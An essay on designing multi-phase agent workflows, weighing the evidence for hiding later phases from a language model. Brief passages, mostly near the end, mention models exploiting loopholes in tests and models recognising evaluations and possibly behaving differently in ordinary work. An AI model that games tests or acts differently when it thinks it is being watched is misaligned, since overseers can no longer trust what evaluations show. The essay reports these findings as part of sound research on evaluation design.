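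A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found effects of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Telling people to ignore the biasing information may not remove the bias. In *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, people who had just matched two names were more likely to decide that two faces matched, even when the researchers told them not to rely on the names. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, likewise argues that willpower and awareness don't remove bias, and that trying to suppress it can make it worse.

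These findings are about people, so they are only an analogy for language models. Unlike an examiner, a model can be restarted with no memory of the suspect's print. Recording a judgment and then logging every change to it is still worth copying. If the user of the booking tool saves the approved specification before the coding phase starts, any later change will be visible. If the requirement for weekly bookings disappears just after the coding agent has failed to make it work, the user can ask why.

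## What is lost when later phases are hidden

Hiding a later phase can take away information that the model needs in the current one. An agent whose only instruction is to ask about the office's meeting rooms might ask what color the walls are, because nothing in its context shows which questions would be useful.

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what someone does later. If the model would guess the answer wrongly with probability w, and a wrong guess would cause L minutes of rework, asking saves w × L minutes on average, minus the time the user takes to answer. As an invented example, suppose the model would guess wrongly about weekly bookings 30% of the time, and fixing the mistake would take an hour. Asking then saves 18 minutes on average, minus perhaps half a minute for the user to answer. A wrong guess about the color of the walls would cause no rework, so L is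 zero. The model can't estimate L without some idea of what the answers will be used for.

This is a reason to show the model the goal, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing interviews by agents that knew the goal with interviews by agents that didn't. The closest experiments are about planning.

### Working backward from the goal

In *Reason from Future*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models alternate between two kinds of step. In a backward step, the model works out what it would need just before reaching the answer. In a forward step, it uses the facts it has to get closer to meeting that need. It stops when the forward and backward steps meet.

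In one word problem, Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes, 10 minutes ahead of James. James swims for 36 minutes and cycles for 85, and the model has to work out how long he runs. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model subtracted the 10 minutes from Jon's time and answered 39. With the new method, it first wrote that James's run is his total time minus his swim and his ride. It then calculated his total time as 170 + 10 = 180 minutes and correctly answered 59.

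The method helped most in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 12 and 12, a backward step might propose 12 + 12 as the last move, which leaves only the 1 and the 2 to use. Llama 3 8B solved 89% of 100 puzzles this way, visiting about 10 intermediate states per puzzle. With a method that only builds forward, it solved 19% and visited about 90 states per puzzle. Xu and colleagues then added a useless 1 to every puzzle. GPT-4's success rate fell from 94% to 76% with the forward method, but only from 95% to 89% with theirs, so having a target seems to have helped it ignore irrelevant material.

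On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the gain over ordinary reasoning was 8 points for Llama and 2 for the stronger Qwen2.5-7B. But when Llama had to reason through the whole chain backward before taking any forward step, it scored 69.8%, compared with 75.6% for ordinary reasoning. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) also found that models plan worse backward than forward. Its remedy was to swap the start and the goal, let the model plan forward in the swapped problem, and have it check candidate plans from both directions. This improved success rates by 4% to 24%.

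Backward reasoning gets less credit in newer work. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to plan backward from the goal. For example, putting one block on another requires first holding the block, so the model adds an earlier step to pick it up. The full system solved 90.8% of 480 problems, compared with 76.3% for the same model trained only on finished plans.

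Most of that gain came from other parts of the system. Software located the fault in each failed plan and another trained model repaired it, which added 9 points. Without repairs, the backward reasoning added an average of only 2.3 points, and its effect varied widely by domain. Success fell in five of the eight domains, including from 82% to 62% on an elevator problem, but rose from 38% to 75% on stacking blocks.

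Larger models may not need a special method. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Prompts that ask for planning have uneven effects. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), two such prompts raised success by up to 20 points in three models, but no prompting strategy helped the fourth.

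Every model in these studies could see the goal, so the results don't show what happens when a designer hides it. They do suggest that a model can make better use of a goal than it does by default, which is some reason not to hide it.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

There is much better evidence that holding back part of the current task does harm. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code and querying databases. In some runs, a model received the complete instruction at once. In others, a simulated user began with the general request and revealed at most one further piece per turn.

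One instruction was a math problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. If the melting rate comes in the last piece of the instruction, a model may answer 3 hours before receiving it and then have to abandon that answer.

Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, and scores were 95.1% of their original level. They also tried two ways of repeating the pieces. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

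| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, all at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List of pieces, all at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The models tended to answer too early, guess at the missing details, and then rely on those answers. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

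The models in these runs also weren't told that more information was coming. If they had known, they might have waited to answer. Laban and colleagues didn't test this, but *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training that taught models to defer their answers until the final turn, along with training on how they answer complete requests. The training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

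Newer models still do worse with split instructions. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models and found that scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). They then replaced the models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the models write the final answer again. This raised scores by only 0.027 on average, about a seventh of the average drop. It helped a lot on function-calling tasks but lowered scores on coding tasks, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping.

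*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the drop isn't inevitable.

Tack, Laban and Neville's *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) separated three things a user may do in a conversation: reveal details gradually, change details already given, or finish one task and switch to a related one. Each happened twice per conversation. The table shows the percentage of final tasks that GPT-5.5 got right.

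| Conversation | Math | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details changed | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches to a related task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |

Switching tasks did the most damage in math and database work. These switches resemble what happens when a designer reveals each phase only after the last one ends but keeps the same conversation going. Tack and colleagues didn't test a version with advance notice, and the earlier tasks also left irrelevant material in the context, so the results don't show that knowing about the switch in advance would have helped. A complete hand-off did help. When the user restated the whole current request at every turn, accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to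 75%, not far below the 80% for a single message.

### A missing phase and a missing detail

These experiments don't show that a model needs to see later phases, because the missing information was part of the current task. Nobody could solve the snowball problem without the melting rate, for example. By contrast, the booking agent can ask excellent questions without knowing how to write tests.

Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a ten-sentence German document, either all at once or two sentences at a time. The scores didn't fall when the text came in pieces. The models could translate the first two sentences properly without seeing the last two, so each new piece added work without making the earlier translations wrong.

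Some phases stand on their own, like those first two sentences, but some depend on information from later ones. If the finished tool has to appear on the small screens outside the meeting rooms, that fact may come from the coding instructions, but it changes what the specification should say. Withholding it from the specification phase would repeat the snowball problem.

### Files that the model may never open

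A designer who moves material to separate files relies on the model to open them when it needs them. In *The Reference-Skip Problem*, a practitioner describes agents that skip such files and improvise. The results look plausible, so nobody notices until something else rejects them or a person spots the mistake. The practitioner, who offers observations but no measurements, believes agents skip a file because the text gives no reason to open it, because the model has already settled on an answer by the time it reaches the reference, or because words such as "for details, see" make the file sound optional.

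Some of the guide's remedies would reveal later phases too early. For example, it recommends moving important files to the start, before the model has formed an answer, but a file about a later phase would then be in view throughout the earlier ones. A better remedy for phased work is to require the output to include something the model can find only in the file, such as the name of one of the file's categories, so that a checker can detect when the file was skipped. Software can also load the file when its phase begins, so that the model doesn't decide whether to open it.

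In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of keeping the same knowledge in one file versus splitting it across referenced files. They flattened each skill into a single file, then reorganized that file into a short main document with supporting files, and checked that the instructions had stayed the same. GPT-5.4 attempted 82 tasks five times with each version, and also without any skill.

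| | No skill | One file | Short file with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 29.0% | 42.0% | 46.1% |
| Skill files used per attempt | – | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.54 | $0.61 |
| Minutes per attempt | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

The agents opened the files and went back to them later in the task. A larger share of their use of the skill came in the last third of the work, 15.5% compared with 8.5%. It is less certain that this improved the results, since the 4-point gain has a margin of error of 6 points and could be zero. The version with references did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44.

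Extra reading tended to help when the files led to code that the agent could test. In one task, an agent with references used a file to set up and run a test, and passed five times out of five. The single-file version had always failed that task. Extra reading helped less when success depended on an exact number or output format. In a task to find a planet's orbital period, agents read and applied the relevant files but still missed the required number.

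He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, found a clearer effect on results, but only with a lot of text. Their agents answered questions about novels. One group had only the raw text. A second had a skill whose short description led to an index of chapters the agents could open. A third had a separate skill for each chapter, with all the chapter descriptions in context from the start.

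For a single book, the index made no clear difference to Codex running GPT-5.4 mini, which was already good at searching the text. With 20 books, its score on open questions in English was 0.26 with raw text, 0.46 with the index and 0.27 with a skill for every chapter. So loading short descriptions of every chapter in advance gave almost none of the index's benefit. But on Chinese questions about 20 books, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with the index (0.40) than with raw text (0.50).

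Neither study hid a later phase. The agents could open any file at any time, and the chapters they left unopened were irrelevant to the question rather than material for a later phase. The studies do suggest that moving later instructions into referenced files is fairly safe for an agent that reads what it needs, and that a designer should check the logs to see whether the agent read them when it needed to.

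### What it costs in tokens, time and attention

Each new session has to read the project's files again. It may also lose the savings from prompt caching, in which a provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges much less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. A session that starts with different instructions can't reuse the previous session's cache. Replacing the instructions or tools in the middle of a conversation can also prevent reuse, because they usually come at the start of the prompt.

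Suppose the booking project has 40,000 tokens of background documents, each of its four phases takes 10 calls to the model, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. In one long conversation, the model reads the documents once at full price and 39 times from the cache, which costs as much as 40,000 × (1 + 3.9) = 196,000 full-price tokens. Using a fresh session for each phase costs as much as 4 × 40,000 × (1 + 0.9) = 304,000, or 108,000 more.

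But the long conversation also carries the text of finished phases. If each phase leaves 30,000 tokens behind, rereading them from the cache in later phases costs 10 × (30,000 + 60,000 + 90,000) / 10 = 180,000, which makes the long conversation more expensive overall. With these invented figures, and hand-offs short enough to ignore, the two designs cost the same when each phase leaves 18,000 tokens behind. Separate sessions can also keep some of the caching if the shared documents come first, in identical form, and the next session starts before the cache expires.

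Fresh sessions can also make the work slower. In a single conversation, an agent that finds a gap while writing the specification can ask the user. In the four-session design, it has to report the gap, and then someone has to reopen the questions, update the list and start the specification again. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study didn't take longer when they opened more files, but they never had to stop and wait for a person.

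If no script runs the phases, someone also has to remember their order. A user who forgets the testing phase may not notice, because the coding agent was never told about it and can't remind them. A checklist that the agents can't read is a simple precaution. There don't seem to be any measurements of how often users forget a phase, or of whether the benefits of hiding phases outweigh the extra attention it requires.

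### A rule for what to show

The evidence supports showing the model the purpose and constraints it needs for the current phase, and withholding the procedure and products of the next.

A constraint is anything that limits what a correct product of the current phase can be. To tell whether a fact about a later phase is a constraint, the designer can imagine that the fact were different and ask whether the current product should change. The user's answers about room bookings would be the same whether the code was in Python or Java, so the questioning agent doesn't need to know the language. But the specification would change if the tool had to run on the screens outside the rooms, so its author needs to know where the tool will run.

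Some parts of the rule have better support than others. The split-instruction studies strongly support showing constraints. There is also good evidence for withholding products such as test cases and expected answers, although doing so deprives agents of useful information. The evidence for withholding procedure is weaker, since showing only the current step improved results by about two points in the cleanest comparison. So when a designer can't tell whether something is a constraint or a procedure, showing it is usually safer.

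Telling the model the purpose requires more care, because some phases work better without it, as the scoring of earnings calls did. A phase meant to measure or report something independently should get a precise description of what to measure, but not the result someone hopes to find.

### A database that has to accept old records

The rule is harder to apply when one phase has to prepare for another. Suppose the office already keeps its bookings in a spreadsheet. One phase designs a database for the new tool, and a later one, the migration, moves the old bookings into it. If the designer of the phases hides the migration completely, the model might propose this table:

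```sql
CREATE TABLE booking (
  id        integer PRIMARY KEY,
  room_id   integer NOT NULL,
  staff_id  integer NOT NULL,
  starts_at timestamp NOT NULL,
  ends_at   timestamp NOT NULL
);
```

The design is sensible for new bookings, but some rows in the spreadsheet have "Sam from sales" instead of a staff number, and the database will reject them because `staff_id` can't be empty. The migration agent then has to invent staff numbers, drop the bookings or ask for a new design.

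Showing the model the whole migration plan could cause the opposite problem. A model that has read a script for copying spreadsheet columns might structure the database like the spreadsheet, because that makes the copying easy. The office would be left with an awkward design long after the migration.

The rule separates the plan into facts that affect the design and steps that don't:

| Part of the migration plan | Show it to the database designer? |
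|---|---|
| The office must keep its old bookings | Yes |
| Some old bookings have a name but no staff number | Yes |
| Some old bookings overlap | Yes, since a ban on overlaps would reject them |
| The old and new tools will both run for two weeks | Yes, as a requirement that both can save bookings |
| The script copies 500 rows at a time | No |
| The migration runs on a Sunday night | No |
| The finished migration script | No |

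With those facts, the model could let `staff_id` be empty and add a column for the old name, along with a check that every booking has one or the other:

```sql
  staff_id  integer,
  old_name  text,
  CHECK (staff_id IS NOT NULL OR old_name IS NOT NULL)
```

The fourth line of the table is the difficult one because running both tools for two weeks is part of the migration procedure but also affects the design. The model needs to know about it, and the designer can restate it as a requirement without describing the rest of the procedure.

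Someone has to find these facts before the design begins. A short research phase could examine the spreadsheet and report how many rows lack a staff number and how many overlap, without proposing a database. A person or agent who knows the migration plan would then turn the report into requirements, much as a case manager decides what a forensic examiner needs to see.

The list of migration constraints given to the database designer will probably be incomplete. When the migration reveals a new constraint, the database designer should get the full, updated list in a fresh session, not a correction at the end of the old one. If new constraints keep appearing, or if nearly every line of the migration plan affects the design, the two phases depend on each other too much to separate, and one agent should plan both.

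## What a model can work out despite the hiding

The questioning agent in the four-session design has no instructions for the specification, the tests or the code, but it may still expect all three because of clues in its context or patterns it learned in training.

### Guessing the next phase

An agent that reads "ask the user about the booking tool" can guess with almost no other hint that a specification comes next, because that is the usual order in the software projects it learned from.

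Training can even lead a model to act on a phase that is not mentioned anywhere in its context. Anthropic's agents, for example, learned to address reviewers, and removing the word "reviewer" from a prompt would not stop this.

Clues can turn a vague expectation into a confident one. Probability theory gives a simple rule for how much a clue should count:

new odds = old odds × (how often the clue appears if tests follow) / (how often it appears if they don't)

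Suppose a model starts with even odds that it will have to write tests later. If it sees a folder named "tests", and such folders are four times as common in projects where tests come later, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A skill description that mentions testing might be an equally strong, independent clue, and would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. These numbers are invented, and a model may not combine clues this neatly. But clues that each look too weak to bother removing can together reveal the later phase.

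The questioning agent can't edit project files, which also suggests that its session comes before the real work. Its completion criterion requires a list of decisions with an answer next to each, which looks a lot like the start of a specification. The designer can't remove this second clue without giving up the criterion.

A designer can check how much the hiding achieves by giving separate copies of the model the same context, asking each what will probably happen next, and then discarding those runs. If nine copies out of ten list a specification, tests and code, the design is hiding only the details. But the question may prompt a guess that the model wouldn't have made during the interview, and being able to guess the next phase doesn't mean the guess affects the work.

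If the model writes down a guess about the hidden phase, such as "they'll want a specification next", the guess can influence every later question for as long as the software keeps that reasoning in the context. A designer can search the reasoning for such guesses, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't make one.

One reason is that models can settle on an action before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads one piece of information from a model's internal activity. Before the reasoning had begun, the probe could often predict whether the model would call a tool. They then altered the internal activity to push the decision the other way, which changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the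 new decision instead of resisting it.

### Told to ignore what it knows

Sometimes a model already knows the outcome from training. Editing the prompt can't remove that knowledge from the weights, so the obvious alternative is to tell the model to ignore it.

Researchers who test forecasting want models that can forecast a past event, such as an election, as though it hadn't happened yet. They could then reuse thousands of past questions whose answers are already known, instead of waiting years for new events.

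In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, so every model had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training data ended. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when none of the answers were known.

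The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who always gives the true outcome a probability of 60% scores 0.16. If the models could ignore what they knew, they would score about the same on both sets of questions.

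The models scored better on questions whose answers they had seen than on those whose answers they hadn't. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. The table shows the remaining gap in Brier points.

| Models | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Models trained to reason at length | 0.086 | 0.097 |

Two checks make it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. Human forecasters scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243. The second check compared two models on questions resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ends but before DeepSeek-V3.2's does. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

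The instruction worked much better on obscure facts than on famous ones. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and world affairs. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to suppress.

Some of the leaks were obvious. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, and gave a probability of 100%. But in an audit of the runs where models reasoned first, over 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. The models trained to reason at length made such references least often, yet they had the largest gap.

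A Gemini model was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It reasoned that a starting estimate might be 10% to 20%, then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. Leaked knowledge of the outcome may have lowered the forecast, but further reasoning without that knowledge could have done the same, so this one case is weak evidence. A leak can be detected only when scores on many questions are better than a forecaster without the answers could achieve.

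The true gap could be larger than the measured one. If some models already had a few of the answers they were supposed to lack, their scores on the later questions were too high. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the dates developers give for the end of training data are unreliable, that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them, and that a system prompt can leak later information.

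Telling a model to disregard information generally does more to stop it from mentioning the information than from using it. The face-matching study found the same problem in people. The instruction still helped here, removing nearly half of the advantage, but a designer can't tell from the output whether it has worked.

This matters when material from a later phase is public. If the booking tool's tests come from a well-known open-source project, telling the model to write code "as if you had never seen the tests" will probably only partly help. New tests are a better solution because the model's weights contain nothing about them. Li and colleagues tried only prompts, so their results don't rule out methods that remove knowledge from the weights.

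### Planning a few words ahead

A model that has guessed or remembered a later phase might also prepare for it internally, without writing about it. Researchers have looked for such planning mostly over much shorter stretches of text, within a line of verse or a single answer.

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they inserted a different word's features at the line break in 25 other poems, the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half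 of the poems they examined.

So a target that the model hasn't written yet can shape the words before it. Designers worry about this pattern on a larger scale, whereas here it spans about half a dozen words.

Finding information about the future inside a model is not enough to show that the model planned. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the current token, and does so because it will help with a later one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the current token, and this happens to be useful later. Similarly, the booking agent may ask who can cancel a booking without having the specification in mind, because the question is worth asking anyway, even though the answer also helps whoever writes the specification.

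To separate the two, they changed how models learn. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and let θᵢ stand for the model's weights as used at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

over every i and every j from i onward. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i reward the model for computing something early that lowers a later error. Removing the second group produces a "myopic" model that has no incentive to prepare. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, the task rewards pre-caching.

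They first built a task that required it. At each position the model received a random number x. Usually it only had to repeat x, but sometimes it had to output

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀)

for the ten previous numbers. Working out ten sines at once is hard for a small model, so it pays to compute each one when its number arrives. Even when only 1% of positions asked for the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26. The ordinary model had learned to prepare for a request that would probably never come.

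On ordinary text, however, small models such as GPT-2 did almost as well with myopic training, which suggests they relied mainly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 results are weak evidence about them.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits the word. They point out that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting in twos takes no planning.

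In their simplest test, models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already be planning to write "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, the 14-billion-parameter one usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the larger model was using the planned word to choose the article. But when the same family of models wrote couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

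Other studies of rhyme seem to disagree about how common planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of 23 open models at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme of the second line and the words leading up to it, even in models with a billion parameters. They call such planning universal. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting the features for "around" there made "around" the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't redirect the rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out."

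Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They found that probes could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. When those two models had to produce the rhyme, they drew on the last word of the first line, and changing the state at that word did change the result. Maar and colleagues intervened at the last word or the line break, whichever worked better, so their method can succeed even in a model that keeps no plan at the line break.

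In two of the three large models, the information about the future that probes could read had almost no effect on what the models wrote. This is a good reason to be careful with any study that relies on probes alone.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning ends

Some probing studies test whether a model has its final answer before it finishes reasoning. The results depend heavily on the kind of question.

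In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from each point in the reasoning, across 12 kinds of task. On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, the probes did better than chance within the first few tokens. On multi-step computation, they stayed close to chance until almost the end. In one task, the model had to work out whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. For Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 51% when one digit was left to count, and 94% once the model had counted it.

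The early signal on knowledge questions was also weak. Answers read from it were less accurate than those the model gave when told to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the signal as a vague gist rather than a worked-out plan.

Larger models may settle easy questions sooner. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed the internal activations of two models, with 120 and 671 billion parameters, and could read the final answer to easy recall questions long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on those questions with similar accuracy, compared with up to 30% on difficult science questions.

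*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the early signal in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe identified the final choice 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% expected from always naming the most common letter. Just before the model first mentioned a different option, the probe usually identified that option instead. At least in this model, the probe mostly picked up what the model was about to write. The paper doesn't present this as contradicting the results from much larger models.

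How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what its training required. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models either to continue sentences from an artificial grammar or to find a path between two points in a network. They measured how much the model's state before it began writing overlapped with its state at each later token. In the grammar task, the overlap fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. In the path-finding task, it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as if the model had worked back from the destination. The early state also held more information about a correct path the model didn't take than about a dead end.

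A model may prepare more as its own text builds up. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small models for 60 random guesses at the heights of British adults. Late in the list, but not near the start, a model's internal state accounted for most of the variation in a number eight tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen's warning applies, though, because later numbers would be easy to predict without any planning if the lists had settled into a pattern.

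### From a line of verse to a phase of work

These studies make it plausible that a model's guess about a later phase could influence its work in the current one. If the questioning model expects to build on a shared calendar, "calendar" could affect its questions much as "rabbit" affected the line about hunger.

These experiments don't show that this happens, and none of them involved a hidden phase. A couplet ends within seconds, in the same context, and its first line nearly determines the rhyme. An interview can run for dozens of turns, and the user's answers keep changing what would make a good specification. Evidence from multi-step computation also suggests that models often don't have a result until they have done the work that produces it.

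Visible instructions could still do harm even if a model plans only a short way ahead. The model can attend to "then write code" every time it produces a token, just as Qwen and Llama attended to the rhyme word, so it doesn't need to carry a plan from one question to the next. A guess it hasn't written down has no fixed place in the text for it to attend to. This is a reason to withhold later instructions even when the model could guess them, though it is an inference from how the models work, not a measured benefit.

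Later phases can also influence earlier ones when the model isn't planning for them. A model that learned to interview clients from examples that always ended in a software specification may ask software questions because of that training. Hiding the specification won't change this, and neither will finding that the model has no plan.

### What hiding can and can't control

Withholding later phases changes what a model can attend to while it works but not its tendencies, so a model that hurries toward any next phase it sees will probably also hurry toward one it has guessed.

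A little arithmetic shows how much guessing can matter. Suppose a model rushes r₁ of its interviews when it can see the later phases and r₀ when it has no idea of them. If it guesses them with probability g, and a guess has the same effect as seeing them, hiding them lowers the rate of rushing by only

(1 − g) × (r₁ − r₀)

With r₁ at 20%, r₀ at 10% and g at 0.7, hiding the later phases lowers the rate from 20% to 17%. An experiment comparing shown and hidden phases would need about 2,600 runs per group to detect that difference, instead of the 200 it would need if the rate fell to 10%. If a smaller experiment found no difference, it might be because knowing about later phases does no harm, or because the model guessed them anyway.

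Withholding therefore protects arbitrary details much better than it protects the general order of the work. A model can easily guess that tests will follow, but it is unlikely to guess that one of them books room 4 from 11:50 to 12:10 on a leap day. This is also why hiding the tests worked so well in ImpossibleBench.

The other ways to control a model's behavior don't depend on its ignorance to the same extent.

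| Method | What it changes | If the model guesses the later phase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | What the model can read | Protects only details it can't guess | Clues and training fill the gaps |
| Clear completion criterion | What counts as finished | Still works | The model may meet it in a superficial way |
| Outside check | Which work goes forward | Still works if the model can't fit its work to the check | The checker misses faults |
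| Training | What the model tends to do | Can still work | Most users can't do it, and it can teach a model to please graders |

In the booking interview, a list with a blank next to each open decision shows what is left to ask, whether or not the model expects a specification. An outside check also works regardless of what the model expects, as long as it examines the right thing. For example, a person can read the list and notice that nobody has asked about cancellations. Both methods address the problem of stopping early better than withholding the later phase does, and they take less work than splitting the task into sessions.

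Withholding works better than the other methods when the danger is that the model sees the content at all. Once a model has seen the expected answer, no criterion can undo that, and a reviewer who gets only the finished analysis can't tell which alternatives the analyst passed over. In those cases, a separate context prevents a problem that the other methods can only try to catch.

Training is the only method in the table that directly changes the model's disposition. For example, loophole use fell steeply between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But a designer who relies on the model behaving well has to test again with each new model.

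Those tests also hide a phase from the model, which isn't supposed to know that someone is judging its behavior. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that models increasingly recognize evaluations, and the earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advised readers to weigh its results alongside such findings. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in ordinary work.

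### Saying nothing and saying something false

A designer who finds that the model keeps guessing the next phase may be tempted to tell it "Nothing will be built from these answers." That is a lie, unlike an instruction such as "Ask the user about the booking tool," which only leaves out the later phases.

A model that lacks information can still ask for it or leave the matter open, but false information gives it a reason to act. If it believes that nobody will build the tool, it could sensibly skip the question about what happens when two people want the same room. If it believes that this is the only phase, it may try to fit a design into the interview, which is the mistake the designer wanted to prevent.

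False statements can also spread to later sessions. The questioning agent might write "for information only, no software planned" at the top of its list, and the next session would receive that line as a fact. A model may also spot the lie if the project folder contains a half-built booking system, and it would then have reason to doubt even the true parts of its instructions.

Some cases fall in between. Cognition stated nothing false when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a larger context window than it could use, but the trick worked because the model misjudged how much room it had. Telling a model to forecast as if it were January 2023 is a request to pretend rather than an attempt to deceive it. The model still knows the answer, though, and the forecasting study measured this weakness.

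Designers can usually avoid false statements by being vague. Chupilkin's prompt, for example, described the number of periods as unknown. For the booking tool, "You will get further instructions when the list is complete" is true and gives no hint of code. It does reveal that something follows, so the designer could leave the sentence out if even that makes the model rush. If the model asks what the answers are for, the software can reply that it can't say yet, or the designer can take the question as a sign that the model needs to know.
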